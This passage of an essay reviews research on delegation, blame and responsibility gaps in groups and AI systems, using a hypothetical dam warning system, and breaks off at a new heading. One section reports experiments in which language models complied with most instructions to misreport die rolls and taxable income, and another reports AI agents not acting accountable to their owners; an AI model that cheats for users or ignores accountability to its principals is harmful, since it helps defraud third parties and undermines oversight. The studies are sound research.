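A human delegate can draw blame away from the dictator without having any real power. In Coffman (2011), *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, a dictator could either share 10 dollars with a poorer player or take up to 10 dollars from an intermediary. The intermediary then had to share 10 dollars with the poorer player, but had to keep at least as much as the dictator had taken. If the dictator took all 10 dollars, the intermediary had to leave the poorer player with nothing. Observers still punished this dictator less than one who had kept the money directly. Coffman argues that people judge an act by its direct results, and that an intermediary distances the dictator from the outcome. Donors to charity also earned less reward when their gift passed through someone else.

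Punishment also shifts when delegating rules out a moral outcome, according to an experiment cited in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022). The intermediary could choose only between two unfair splits. Dictators who used the intermediary were punished less and earned more than those who chose an unfair split directly. Receivers punished the intermediary more when the intermediary had chosen the split than when the dictator had, but not when the intermediary could only start a random draw. Their willingness to blame someone for choosing between two bad options may help explain why operators are blamed for the failures of systems they barely control.

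Dictators can do more harm if they can choose their delegate. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing. People tended to hire the agents who gave least, so agents who wanted to be hired had a reason to give little. Bartling and Fischbacher read the result as diffused responsibility, in which the person hiring feels less responsible and the agent feels he is only carrying out orders. In their own game, the computer chose the dictator's delegate, which may be why unfair splits did not become more common there.

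Attempts to shift blame can also backfire if people notice them. *Shifting Blame?*, an experiment on spokespersons, found that receivers punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more heavily when the spokesperson announced an unfair split and there was room to shift blame. Spokespersons tended to express regret, while decision makers tended to claim the split was necessary, and receivers seem to have seen the regret as evasive.

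Hill, in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, doubts that these games measure blame, because players may see nothing blameworthy in an unequal split. Bartling and Fischbacher's 71 receivers were divided, with 29 taking the maximum from a dictator who chose the unfair split and 19 taking nothing from anyone. Hill therefore tested blame more directly, and Feier and colleagues count his experiment among those in which people blamed a delegate who was effectively powerless. Unlike the receivers in these games, an inquiry into a dam failure could ask the official why she had delegated.

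### When a machine makes the mistake

In most of these games the harm came from somebody's greed, but a machine is more likely to do harm by making a mistake. Feier and colleagues therefore designed an experiment about mistakes. They gave 149 people at a German university ten visual logic puzzles. Each person then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count towards a bonus for another participant. For about half of them the delegate was another person, and for the rest it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. A computer drew one of the ten answers at random, and the other participant received the bonus only if that answer was correct. That participant could raise or lower the first person's pay by up to 4 euros.

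Most people were forgiving, and average pay went up even after a failure. In the group with the algorithm, people who had relied on their own wrong answer gained an average of 0.85 euros, while those whose algorithm had failed gained 1.30 euros. If delegating made no difference, a gap that large would occur about 4% of the time. In the group with human delegates, the average gains were 0.73 and 0.83 euros, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

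This evidence that delegating to a machine deflects blame better than delegating to a person is weaker than it looks. Feier and colleagues tested each group separately and found a clear gap in one but not the other, which does not establish that the two gaps differ. A rough calculation from their averages and p-values suggests that a difference this large between the gaps would arise by chance about one time in five.

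The participants did not exploit any protection the algorithm offered. Fifty-six per cent of those who could delegate to the algorithm did so, compared with 46 per cent of those who could delegate to a person, a difference that was not statistically significant. People had a good reason to delegate, since they did so mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

The evidence that people feel less responsible when they decide with a machine is no firmer. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, had people divide money jointly with either another person or a machine, and found no effect on how responsible or guilty they felt. An earlier version with the same title (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017) reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility. Both versions found at most a small, statistically insignificant effect on what people chose.

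Observers treat a machine differently from a die. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) found that people saw even a basic AI assistant as sharing responsibility with its user, though they also regarded it as a tool. People gave assistants that played an active part more credit than blame. If that holds for the dam, a correct warning would improve the system's reputation more than a missed one would damage it.

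### Asking for a six without saying so

A machine can also make it easier to ask for wrongdoing. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a task in which participants saw a die roll and reported the number. For each of ten rolls, they earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others used one of three interfaces to instruct a simple program to report for them.

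| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report each number | 95% |
| A program following rules | State which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Pick an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

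The figures come from two experiments, with 597 and 801 participants, that gave very similar results. People who turn a dial towards profit can have the program lie without specifying how, which they would have to do if they wrote a rule such as "if the roll is one, report six". Köbis and colleagues expected this difference, but they did not expect honesty to fall by 20 points among people who had to spell out the rules. Vagueness cannot explain that fall, so delegating seems to have made cheating easier in some other way as well.

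The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have seemed honest about 14 per cent of the time. But random choice would also have put only 14 per cent at the profit end. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, implies that more than a quarter of participants chose that end. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers instead of the three categories.

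The stakes were tiny. The ten rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who cheated as much as possible earned 60. Because everybody had the same 25 cents to gain, the experiment can show that changing the interface changed what people asked for, but not how many people would cheat for a large sum or when a lie could put somebody in danger. Some people may not bother to cheat for 25 cents, and others may cheat only because it seems harmless. A county official who sets the dam's AI system to "avoid unnecessary evacuations" may be accepting more misses without having to say so, but she could also lose her job, and she has neighbours in the valley.

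When delegation was optional, about half of participants chose it, regardless of which interface they had. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would delegate with the vaguer interfaces, the examples and the dial. Participants' answers to questions about guilt and other moral emotions also showed no clear pattern.

Delegating to a program can make people behave better rather than worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this in a game where players must together contribute enough to avert a shared loss. Selfishness is less tempting in this game because a player who gives too little may suffer the loss along with everyone else.

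### Delegates who refuse

Köbis and colleagues then compared human delegates with large language models, giving both written instructions. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions requested some cheating, and people requested no more of it from the model than from a person. In a second task, participants reported income on which a 35 per cent "tax" went to the Red Cross. They intended the model to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a human delegate 85.0 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference.

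Human delegates and the language model GPT-4 differed far more in how often they complied than in the instructions they received. When told to cheat fully on the die rolls, 42 per cent of human delegates complied, compared with 93 per cent of GPT-4's responses. In the tax task the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. The human delegates earned a bonus for doing what the writer of the instructions wanted, so those who refused gave up money. GPT-4 complied just as readily with instructions that people had written for a human, so the wording does not explain the difference.

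A person who asks another person to cheat therefore runs a real risk of being refused. Most delegates in Bartling and Fischbacher's game also chose the fair split when the dictator left the choice to them. Delegators can reduce this risk if they are able to choose their delegate. When Köbis and colleagues let participants select a delegate by its past reports, they preferred dishonest delegates, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Hamman and colleagues' participants had similarly preferred mean agents.

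The results were similar for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. The newest of these models dates from December 2024, so the compliance rates may not hold for current systems. Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the instructions. General reminders about fairness and integrity did little to stop most of the models from cheating on the die rolls. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, but a user who wanted the model to cheat would have no reason to include it.

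## Whether a decision can leave nobody responsible

Experiments on delegation can show whom people blame, but not who deserves blame. Some philosophers argue that no individual deserves blame for certain group decisions. Their claim is not about missing evidence. Investigators of a dam failure may struggle to work out who contributed what, and better records would help with that. But in the cases these philosophers describe, investigators could know every member's vote and motives and still find no member who deserves blame.

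### A launch that most of the panel opposed

Suppose three engineers, Ruiz, Stein and Tran, have to decide whether to launch a crewed rocket. The rules allow a launch only if the weather and the booster's seals are both acceptable. The engineers vote on each condition separately, and the rocket launches if a majority finds each one acceptable.

| | Weather acceptable? | Seals acceptable? | Own view on launching |
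|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz | Yes | Yes | Launch |
| Stein | Yes | No | Don't launch |
| Tran | No | Yes | Don't launch |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Don't launch |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the rocket launches. But Stein and Tran each believe that a required condition has failed, and a direct vote on launching would have gone two to one against. The philosopher Philip Pettit called this kind of mismatch the discursive dilemma.

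If the rocket explodes, the inquiry can still point to Ruiz, who wanted to launch. Szigeti (2014), in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?*, notes that with only two conditions, some member will agree with the result. With a third condition, there may be no such member. Suppose the crew's escape system must also be acceptable, and Ruiz doubts only the escape system, Stein only the seals and Tran only the weather. Every condition still passes by two to one, so the rocket launches even though all three engineers think it should not.

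Pettit argues from such cases that a group can be responsible when none of its members is. Each engineer answered honestly, opposed the launch and could not foresee how the others would vote, so it seems unfair to blame any of them. Yet people would readily blame one person who had made the same decision alone, so Pettit holds the panel itself responsible. In *Group Agency* (2011), he and List say that a responsible group must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options and have enough control to act on its judgement. Pettit also worried, in a passage quoted in *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021), that exempting groups from responsibility would allow abuses for which nobody answers.

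Szigeti rejects the conclusion. He argues that if an individual did something culpable, people can blame that individual, and if nobody did, nobody is responsible, though the victims may still have a claim to redress. He also defends whoever wrote the voting rule, because every alternative is open to objection too. If the panel had voted directly on whether to launch, the rocket's owners could have objected that a majority found each condition satisfied. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no way of combining judgements on connected questions can always both respect members' views on each question and keep the group's answers consistent.

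This defence suits Szigeti's own example, a university committee deciding on tenure, better than it suits a rocket launch. If a majority of the engineers believe that all the conditions hold, each condition also has a majority. A direct vote on the launch therefore never approves one that separate votes on the conditions would have stopped, and it sometimes stops one that they would have approved. If an explosion is far worse than a delay, the people who chose separate votes could have chosen a more cautious rule, and an inquiry can ask why they did not.

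### Voting against one's own judgement

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees deny that Pettit's example leaves a responsibility void. They argue that people can be responsible for an outcome they could not have prevented, as long as their conduct helped cause it and a reasonable alternative was less likely to do so. In the version with two conditions, Stein's vote that the weather was acceptable helped the launch go ahead. If she had voted no on both conditions, the weather condition would have failed by two votes to one and the rocket would not have launched.

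To do that, Stein would have had to call the weather bad when she thought it was fine. Braham and van Hees regard such strategic voting as a reasonable option, so in their view this void arises only if morality forbids it. Strategic voting is easier to accept on a hiring committee than on a safety panel, where other people may rely on the weather verdict. But Stein may also have been able to ask for a direct vote, refuse to sign the launch order, or tell the others that the seals alone were reason to stop. If she had these options, which did not require lying, and kept silent, she bears some responsibility.

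Duijf and Van De Putte turned the reply into a general test. They assume that members know how the rule works, have no idea how the others will vote, and may vote untruthfully. One vote is better than another for avoiding a result if it avoids the result in every situation where the other would, and in at least one more. A member is responsible for a result if they could have cast a better vote for avoiding it.

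Voting no on every condition is the best way for an engineer to avoid a launch. The rocket cannot launch unless at least two of the three engineers vote yes on at least one condition, so at least two are responsible for any launch. If all three vote yes on every condition, all three are responsible, even though none of them could have changed the result alone.

Responsibility voids return in some procedures where the same answer can count for a decision in one situation and against it in another. In Duijf and Van De Putte's example, three experts advise a government on a farm policy. They vote on whether the policy would create inequality among farmers, whether it would produce a food surplus and whether society needs a surplus. The policy goes ahead only if the vote finds no inequality and the answers to the other two questions match.

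If all three experts answer that the policy would create a surplus and no inequality, but that society doesn't need a surplus, the committee rejects the policy. An expert who wanted to avoid rejection could instead deny that there would be a surplus, which would make her own answers match. But if the other two agreed that society needed a surplus and disagreed about whether the policy would produce one, her denial would cause the rejection. No other vote is better in every situation, so by this test none of the experts is responsible for rejecting the policy. Someone is always responsible for an approval, because answering that the policy creates inequality always counts against it.

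Duijf and Van De Putte prove that a procedure has no responsibility voids if a given answer to each question always counts in the same direction, whatever the other answers are. Many safety checklists meet this condition, since each "no" is a reason against going ahead. A launch rule would be more vulnerable to voids if it required seal heaters to be on in cold weather and off in warm weather.

The farm example is less troubling than it looks. It seems odd that nobody is responsible when each expert gave answers that supported rejection and the committee rejected the policy, but that verdict depends on the assumption that the experts know nothing about how the others will vote. Experts who had discussed the policy for an hour would know a good deal about that, and Duijf and Van De Putte leave this case for future work.

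### Voids, fragments and dictators

When several people are responsible for a decision, they may be responsible for different parts of it, which Braham and van Hees call fragmentation. They imagine an economics department deciding whether to hire Ben, Alice or Charlie. Ben and Alice work on social choice theory, and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, and the chair breaks it in favour of Ben. A member who voted for Alice helped bring about the hiring of a social choice theorist, and could have made that less likely by voting for Charlie. A member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man, but not of a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

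They prove that if a decision procedure never leaves a void and never fragments responsibility, it has a dictator, meaning one person who can force any outcome whatever the others do. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- There are at least three possible outcomes, and each person assigns probabilities to what the others will do.
- Only individuals can be responsible, and all their alternatives are reasonable.
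- Every way of grouping the outcomes counts as a feature that somebody should be responsible for.
- A choice that does least to avoid contributing to a feature also does most to avoid contributing to its opposite.

The theorem does not apply to a simple vote on whether to launch, which has only two outcomes, but it does apply if a day's delay is added as an option. The assumption about features is demanding, because many groupings of outcomes have no moral importance. Braham and van Hees reply that the proof does not need every grouping. The theorem guarantees only that some combination of choices produces a void or fragmentation, and that combination may be rare.

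Braham and van Hees would choose fragmentation over a void, because a void after a disaster such as the Bhopal gas leak would let culpable managers escape responsibility. But fragmentation also has an awkward consequence. In the 2000 US presidential election, people who voted for Ralph Nader in Florida could have made George W. Bush's victory less likely by voting for Al Gore. Braham and van Hees therefore count them as responsible for Bush's victory, even though most of them strongly opposed it. Like Stein, they could have avoided responsibility only by casting a vote that misrepresented their views.

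### Who could have guaranteed a different outcome

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, use a stricter test. A person is responsible for an outcome if, at some point before it, they had a strategy that would have prevented it no matter what anyone else did. They say a procedure allows diffusion of responsibility if two or more people can be responsible for the same outcome. Their definition concerns who had power over the outcome, regardless of what the people involved feel.

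Suppose the US Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it and Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have made the bill law by signing it, and Congress, which Naumov and Tao treat as a single agent, could have done so by overriding the veto. Both are responsible for the bill's failure. The Articles of Confederation, which preceded the Constitution, had no president, which avoided this overlap but let Congress decide everything alone.

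Naumov and Tao prove that when people act one at a time and see every earlier move, avoiding diffusion always concentrates power in a similar way. With two people, one must be a dictator from the start. With more than two, the procedure must be an "elected dictatorship", which means that however events unfold, it reaches a point where one person can force any of the available outcomes.

For two people and two outcomes, a short argument shows why. Call the people A and B. In a finite game of this kind, if A cannot force a yes, B can force a no, and if A cannot force a no, B can force a yes. That leaves three possibilities:

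- One person can force both outcomes and is a dictator.
- Both can force a yes, so both are responsible whenever the answer is no.
- Both can force a no, so both are responsible whenever the answer is yes.

If two parties make a decision and neither is a dictator, there is always an outcome for which both are responsible. The converse is false, because an elected dictatorship can still allow diffusion. In the American legislative procedure, for example, Congress can force either result, by rejecting a bill or by passing it and overriding any veto, yet it can share responsibility with the President.

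The argument fails when people act at the same time, because there may be nobody who can force an outcome. Suppose the three engineers vote on the launch by secret ballot, and the majority wins. Any one of them can be outvoted by the other two, so no engineer can guarantee a launch or prevent one. By Naumov and Tao's test, nobody is responsible for the result, even if the vote is unanimous. The ballot avoids diffusion without a dictator only because it creates this void.

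Braham and van Hees would instead hold everyone who voted for a fatal launch responsible, since each could have made their own contribution less likely. Their test is more plausible for assigning blame, because three people who voted to poison a town's water could hardly excuse themselves by each pointing out that the other two could have outvoted them. Naumov and Tao's test is useful for finding out before a disaster whether anyone has the power to stop it alone.

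### Responsibility for acting and for failing to act

In their other 2025 paper, *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao apply the test to the launch of American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The President must authorise the launch, and two officers must then turn their keys at the same moment. The keys are 12 feet apart, so one officer cannot turn both. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, because any of them could have prevented it. If one officer refuses, nobody is responsible for the lack of a launch, because neither officer could have guaranteed one. Even if the President decides against a launch, the President is not responsible for the lack of one, because the officers might not have turned their keys anyway. Naumov and Tao note that the President would be responsible in another sense, for having seen to it that no launch took place.

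A dam committee that needs a unanimous vote to order an evacuation is in a similar position. Every member is responsible for a false alarm, because each could have blocked the evacuation, and nobody is responsible for a miss. If one vote is enough to order an evacuation, everyone is responsible for a miss and nobody for a false alarm. In both cases, nobody is responsible for the error that the decision rule makes more likely.

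For yes-or-no decisions, Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure avoids gaps exactly when it is an elected dictatorship, provided that people know all the earlier moves. Their example is a dean who can make an unpopular decision alone or pass it to a committee of three that votes by secret ballot. The dean is always responsible, having been able to decide the matter either way before handing it over, and the committee members never are. The county official who chooses to convene a committee is in the dean's position, but if the law gave the decision to the committee from the start, nobody would be responsible.

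Having people choose in a fixed order can close a responsibility gap, but it can also leave the gap open or produce diffusion instead. Suppose three engineers vote aloud in turn on whether to launch. If the first two vote yes, nobody is responsible for the launch, because neither of them could have been sure of stopping it by voting no; the other two might have outvoted them. If the first votes no and the other two vote yes, those two are both responsible, because either could have stopped the launch by voting no.

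In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov describe a case where a responsibility gap remains whichever party decides first. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the first to decide refuses, neither could have guaranteed that the prisoner would live. Jiang and Naumov also prove that testing a procedure for gaps or diffusion is at least as hard as any problem in the class NP, so a fast method that works for every large organisation is unlikely to exist.

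These results mostly assume that people know what their choices will do. Naumov and Tao show why that matters with an example in which one person holds out a short straw and a long straw, and another person picks one. The picker can always avoid the short straw, but doesn't know which choice would do so. It seems wrong to blame the picker, so some researchers require that a responsible person also knew how to prevent the outcome. The reviewer of the dam's AI system may likewise have the power to prevent an error without knowing whether to approve the evacuation order or cancel it.

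### Gaps left by machines

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 to discuss machines whose behaviour their makers cannot foresee. Manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but they don't have the same control over a machine that learns. According to the summary in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Matthias thought society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for what they do. Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) distinguishes fatalists, who think the gap is unavoidable, from deflationists, who think existing institutions can deal with it.

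Whether the gap can be closed depends on what kind of responsibility is missing. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguished four kinds, which *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) lists as gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. If the dam's AI system fails to draft an evacuation order, there is a culpability gap if nobody deserves blame, a moral accountability gap if the people involved cannot explain the failure to one another or to the victims, and a public accountability gap if the official cannot explain it to an inquiry. An active responsibility gap exists before the failure if nobody regards it as their job to step in when the system produces no order. The county could close this last gap immediately by giving somebody that job, but a culpability gap might remain whatever the county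 did.

Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Bleher and Braun (2022) explain in *Diffused responsibility* that he thinks people routinely assign responsibility in complicated situations. Pet owners, for example, answer for damage their animals cause, even if they could not foresee or directly control it. The example shows that the law can make somebody pay without proof that they controlled what happened. It is weaker evidence that the owner deserves blame, and blame is what Matthias's argument puts in doubt.

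*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and calls the gap a mirage. It argues that AI systems built to optimise a goal cannot bear responsibility, so none can pass to them from people. Designers answer for the system's architecture, those who deploy it for the setting they put it in, and operators for checking its output. This division of duties is sensible, but it doesn't follow that somebody is to blame for every harm. All three could take reasonable care and the system could still make an error that none of them could have foreseen, just as people may be innocent when a bridge collapses in an unprecedented flood.

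Bleher and Braun see the immediate problem as too many parties who could be held responsible. They discuss a "digital tumor board", a neural network that scores breast cancer treatments to help a panel of doctors choose. If a bad recommendation harms a patient, those parties include the network's developers, the company that supplied it, the hospital and even the people whose data trained it. German hospitals already divide responsibility among the treating doctor, the head of department and the management. Bleher and Braun argue that such diffusion creates a responsibility gap only when institutions manage it badly, for example when uncertainty about who is responsible prevents a patient from getting compensation.

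In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps may be worth accepting. He considers decisions in which every option wrongs somebody, such as which of two patients should get the only ventilator. People who make such choices can carry guilt for years, even if they chose as well as anyone could. In his view, handing some of these decisions to machines could spare people that burden.

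Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that somebody ought to carry the burden of a high-stakes decision. She thinks a person sentenced to life in prison, or refused life-saving treatment by an insurer, deserves a decision from someone who understands what it means for a human life. In her view, something is missing when an AI system decides, even if human experts would have reached the same conclusion. Her main cases are judges and doctors, who have a duty of care and usually have time to think. Her argument applies less directly to an official who has the same duty but only minutes to evacuate a valley.

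### Whether the argument for groups carries over

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats assigning responsibility among several AI agents as the same problem as assigning it within any other group. The two are alike in one respect, because reasonable choices by a developer, a county and a reviewer can combine into a missed evacuation that none of them would have approved, just as the engineers' reasonable answers can combine into a launch they all think is wrong.

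Braham and van Hees's reply to Pettit is harder to apply when a machine is involved. Stein could see how the votes would combine, so she knew that voting no on everything was the best way to avoid a launch. A developer may not know which change to the training data would have prevented a particular miss. But the developer could have tested the system for longer or declined to sell it, and the county could have declined to buy it. They may be responsible for those choices even if nobody is to blame for the miss.

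An error can be harder to trace when AI agents interact than when a committee decides, because committee members can at least say what they were asked to do and by whom. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents did not reliably act as if they were accountable to their owners. They tried to satisfy competing social cues, and sometimes no single person could reasonably take responsibility for the results. When agents also trigger one another's actions, responsibility spreads across their owners, users and designers.

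Other obstacles are older than AI. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people accountable for what computers do: many people contribute to a system, people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies own software while disclaiming liability for it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) cites her in warning that responsibility for autonomous agents could become too diffuse to have any force.

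Many hands are as common in committees as in software projects, and an official can use a committee as a scapegoat too. The other two barriers, accepting bugs as inevitable and disclaiming liability, apply more to products. When a panel of engineers makes a decision that kills a crew, nobody tells the families that some errors are inevitable, and the panel cannot make the public accept a licence that disclaims liability for its votes. Courts and legislatures could remove the liability barrier without settling whether a machine can be a moral agent.

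Pettit's remedy of blaming the group works partly because a group can respond. A company can pay compensation, dismiss a manager and change how it tests its products. Even if List is right that AI systems might one day bear responsibility, the dam's system has no money and no standing before an inquiry, so blaming it would do nothing for the families. But the developer and the county meet List and Pettit's conditions far more clearly than their software does. If no individual is to blame for the missed evacuation, Pettit's argument gives the families a reason to hold those organisations responsible, whether or not the system is responsible too.

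A responsibility gap is less likely with the threshold or the statistical model, provided that the county records who chose the number and why, because anyone can work out in advance what a given set of readings will lead to. The official could also have ordered people out herself, which makes her responsible by Naumov and Tao's test whichever delegate she chose. She would no longer meet that test if the county took away her power to overrule the result.

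## Why more voters and more checks may not mean fewer errors

The residents mainly need the decision about the dam to be correct, whoever is responsible for it. The classic argument for giving the decision to a committee is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote between two options, one of which is right. Each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

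If each of the five committee members is right 70 per cent of the time, the chance that at least three of them are right is

0.7^5 + 5 × 0.7^4 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7^3 × 0.3^2 ≈ 0.84.

With 25 such members, it is 98 per cent. But if each member is right only 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because the storm is unlike any they have seen, the majority in a group of five is right 32 per cent of the time, and in a group of 25 only 15 per cent. Even competent members could break the theorem's other assumptions, since they might all trust the same faulty gauge or some might vote against their own judgement.

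### Voting to convict a defendant who seems innocent

People who want the right outcome can have a good reason to vote against their own judgement. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed this in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), a mathematical model of juries. Suppose 12 jurors each form a private impression of the defendant that is correct 80 per cent of the time. They vote without talking, and the court convicts only if all 12 vote to convict.

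A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent can affect the verdict only if the other 11 all vote to convict. If those 11 are voting on their own impressions, each vote to convict is four times as likely when the defendant is guilty as when the defendant is innocent (0.8/0.2). The 11 votes multiply the odds of guilt by 4^11, and the juror's own contrary impression divides them by 4. That leaves 4^10, or about a million to one in favour of guilt. Because the juror's vote matters only in this case, the juror should vote to convict.

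If everyone reasoned this way, all 12 would vote to convict whatever they thought, and their votes would carry no information. In equilibrium, jurors who think the defendant is guilty always vote to convict, and the rest do so some of the time. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start and jurors want to convict only if they are at least 90 per cent sure. Let *x* be the chance that a juror with an impression of innocence votes to convict. Any given juror then votes to convict a guilty defendant with probability *g* = 0.8 + 0.2*x* and an innocent one with probability *i* = 0.2 + 0.8*x*. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent is undecided when

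(*g*/*i*)^11 × (0.2/0.8) = 0.9/0.1,

which gives an *x* of about 0.58. The same assumptions give these error rates:

| Rule and behaviour | Chance of convicting an innocent defendant | Chance of acquitting a guilty one |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, with everyone voting on their own impression | About 1 in 244 million | 93% |
| Unanimity, in equilibrium | 0.7% | 65% |
| Seven votes out of 12, in equilibrium | 0.4% | 2% |

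With seven votes required, honest voting is an equilibrium, and the jury makes fewer errors of both kinds than it does under unanimity. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's own example, unanimity also led to more convictions of innocent people than majority rule or any other supermajority rule. In *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, Duggan and Martinelli (1998) proved that this holds generally when each juror has only two possible impressions. When they allowed for impressions of any strength, they found that as a jury grows, its errors disappear under every rule except unanimity. In the example above, enlarging the jury under unanimity raises the chance of convicting an innocent defendant towards 0.8 per cent.

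Feddersen said in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007) that such a juror is in effect delegating the decision to the group. The same could happen at the dam if an evacuation needed a unanimous vote. A member who thinks the dam is sound might vote to evacuate because her vote matters only if her four colleagues have seen danger.

The result depends on two features of the model that real juries usually lack. In the model, one vote to acquit frees the defendant for good, and the jurors never discuss the case. In an actual trial, a divided jury often leads to a mistrial, after which prosecutors can try again. When a mistrial is possible, a vote can also matter if the other 11 jurors want to acquit, so a juror cannot assume that everyone else has seen evidence of guilt. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) showed that honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly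 general conditions if the model includes either mistrials or discussion. Unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

Discussion helps because jurors can pool their impressions before they vote. Duggan and Martinelli note that one straw vote is enough to do this if each juror has only two possible impressions, though finer degrees of doubt are harder to convey. Discussion also requires people to share what they know, which groups often fail to do.

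Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), using groups of three or six who voted by majority or unanimity, with or without discussion beforehand. Under unanimity, many people voted for the equivalent of conviction against their own information, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. But the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what the theory predicted. For the groups that had no discussion, the experimenters could explain both results by assuming that people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. A mistaken vote to acquit matters more under unanimity, because one such vote blocks a conviction.

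Theory also predicts that unanimity will do just as badly when jurors vote in turn, but *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* found that people behaved quite differently when they voted in sequence than when they voted simultaneously. Feddersen himself warned that the model describes incentives rather than how people reason, and that it was no basis for abolishing unanimous verdicts. For the dam committee, the experiments support the modest precaution of having members state their own estimates before anyone votes.

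### One fault behind several checks

Honest voting does not help if everyone's information is wrong for the same reason. Suppose three inspectors check the dam for cracks, and each misses 10 per cent of them. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same crack 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, of the time. Now suppose that in 20 per cent of cases they all work from the same drone photographs, which fail to show the crack one time in ten. The chance that all three miss it becomes

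0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0208.

That is about 2.1 per cent, some twenty times as high. Each inspector still misses 10 per cent of cracks, so the county could not detect the problem by reviewing their individual records. Adding inspectors would barely help, because the photographs alone account for 2 percentage points. Using shared photographs half as often would cut the figure to about 1.1 per cent.

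### Checkers who rely on one another

Inspectors can also undo the benefit of a second check by trying less hard. Suppose one inspector working alone misses 10 per cent of cracks. The county adds a second, and each now relies on the other and misses 35 per cent. Even if their mistakes are still independent, both miss the same crack about 12 per cent of the time (0.35 × 0.35), which is more than the first inspector missed alone.

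Two inspectors are worse than one only if each misses more than about 32 per cent of cracks (the square root of 0.1), over three times the 10 per cent that one inspector misses when working alone. With three inspectors, the limit is about 46 per cent. In experiments on the volunteer's dilemma, larger groups often produced a volunteer more reliably even though each person was less likely to volunteer, so a second inspector will often be worth having. But the county cannot count on a second inspector to reduce the share of missed cracks from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, as it could if both worked as carefully as they would alone.

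The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this reasoning to nuclear security in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to post more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure, because guards may leave the work to one another and managers who feel better protected may take more risks. Adding a safeguard can also add a new way to fail. Institutional Investor's *Fail Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* retells two of his examples. Two more engines make an aircraft less likely to lose all power, but any engine could explode and bring it down. A larger force of guards is more likely to include an infiltrator.

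If one guard in a thousand would help a thief, a force of ten has a 1 per cent chance of including such a guard, and a force of 100 has a chance of nearly 10 per cent. The larger force is a greater danger if one guard can let the thief in alone, as in the mouse groups, where one person willing to do harm was enough. The danger is much smaller if every door takes two guards to open, and a site needs enough guards to follow that rule.

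In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn adds that a bigger force could backfire in other ways, such as by weakening guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. He cites interviews with guards and other evidence that such effects appeared at some American nuclear power plants after regulators ordered more security. The interviews are useful evidence about morale, but they cannot show whether the plants became easier to attack. Bunn also points out that, despite these arguments, more guards could still bring a large benefit. The arguments are reasons for planners to think about what the extra guards will do.

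### Mortgages that defaulted together

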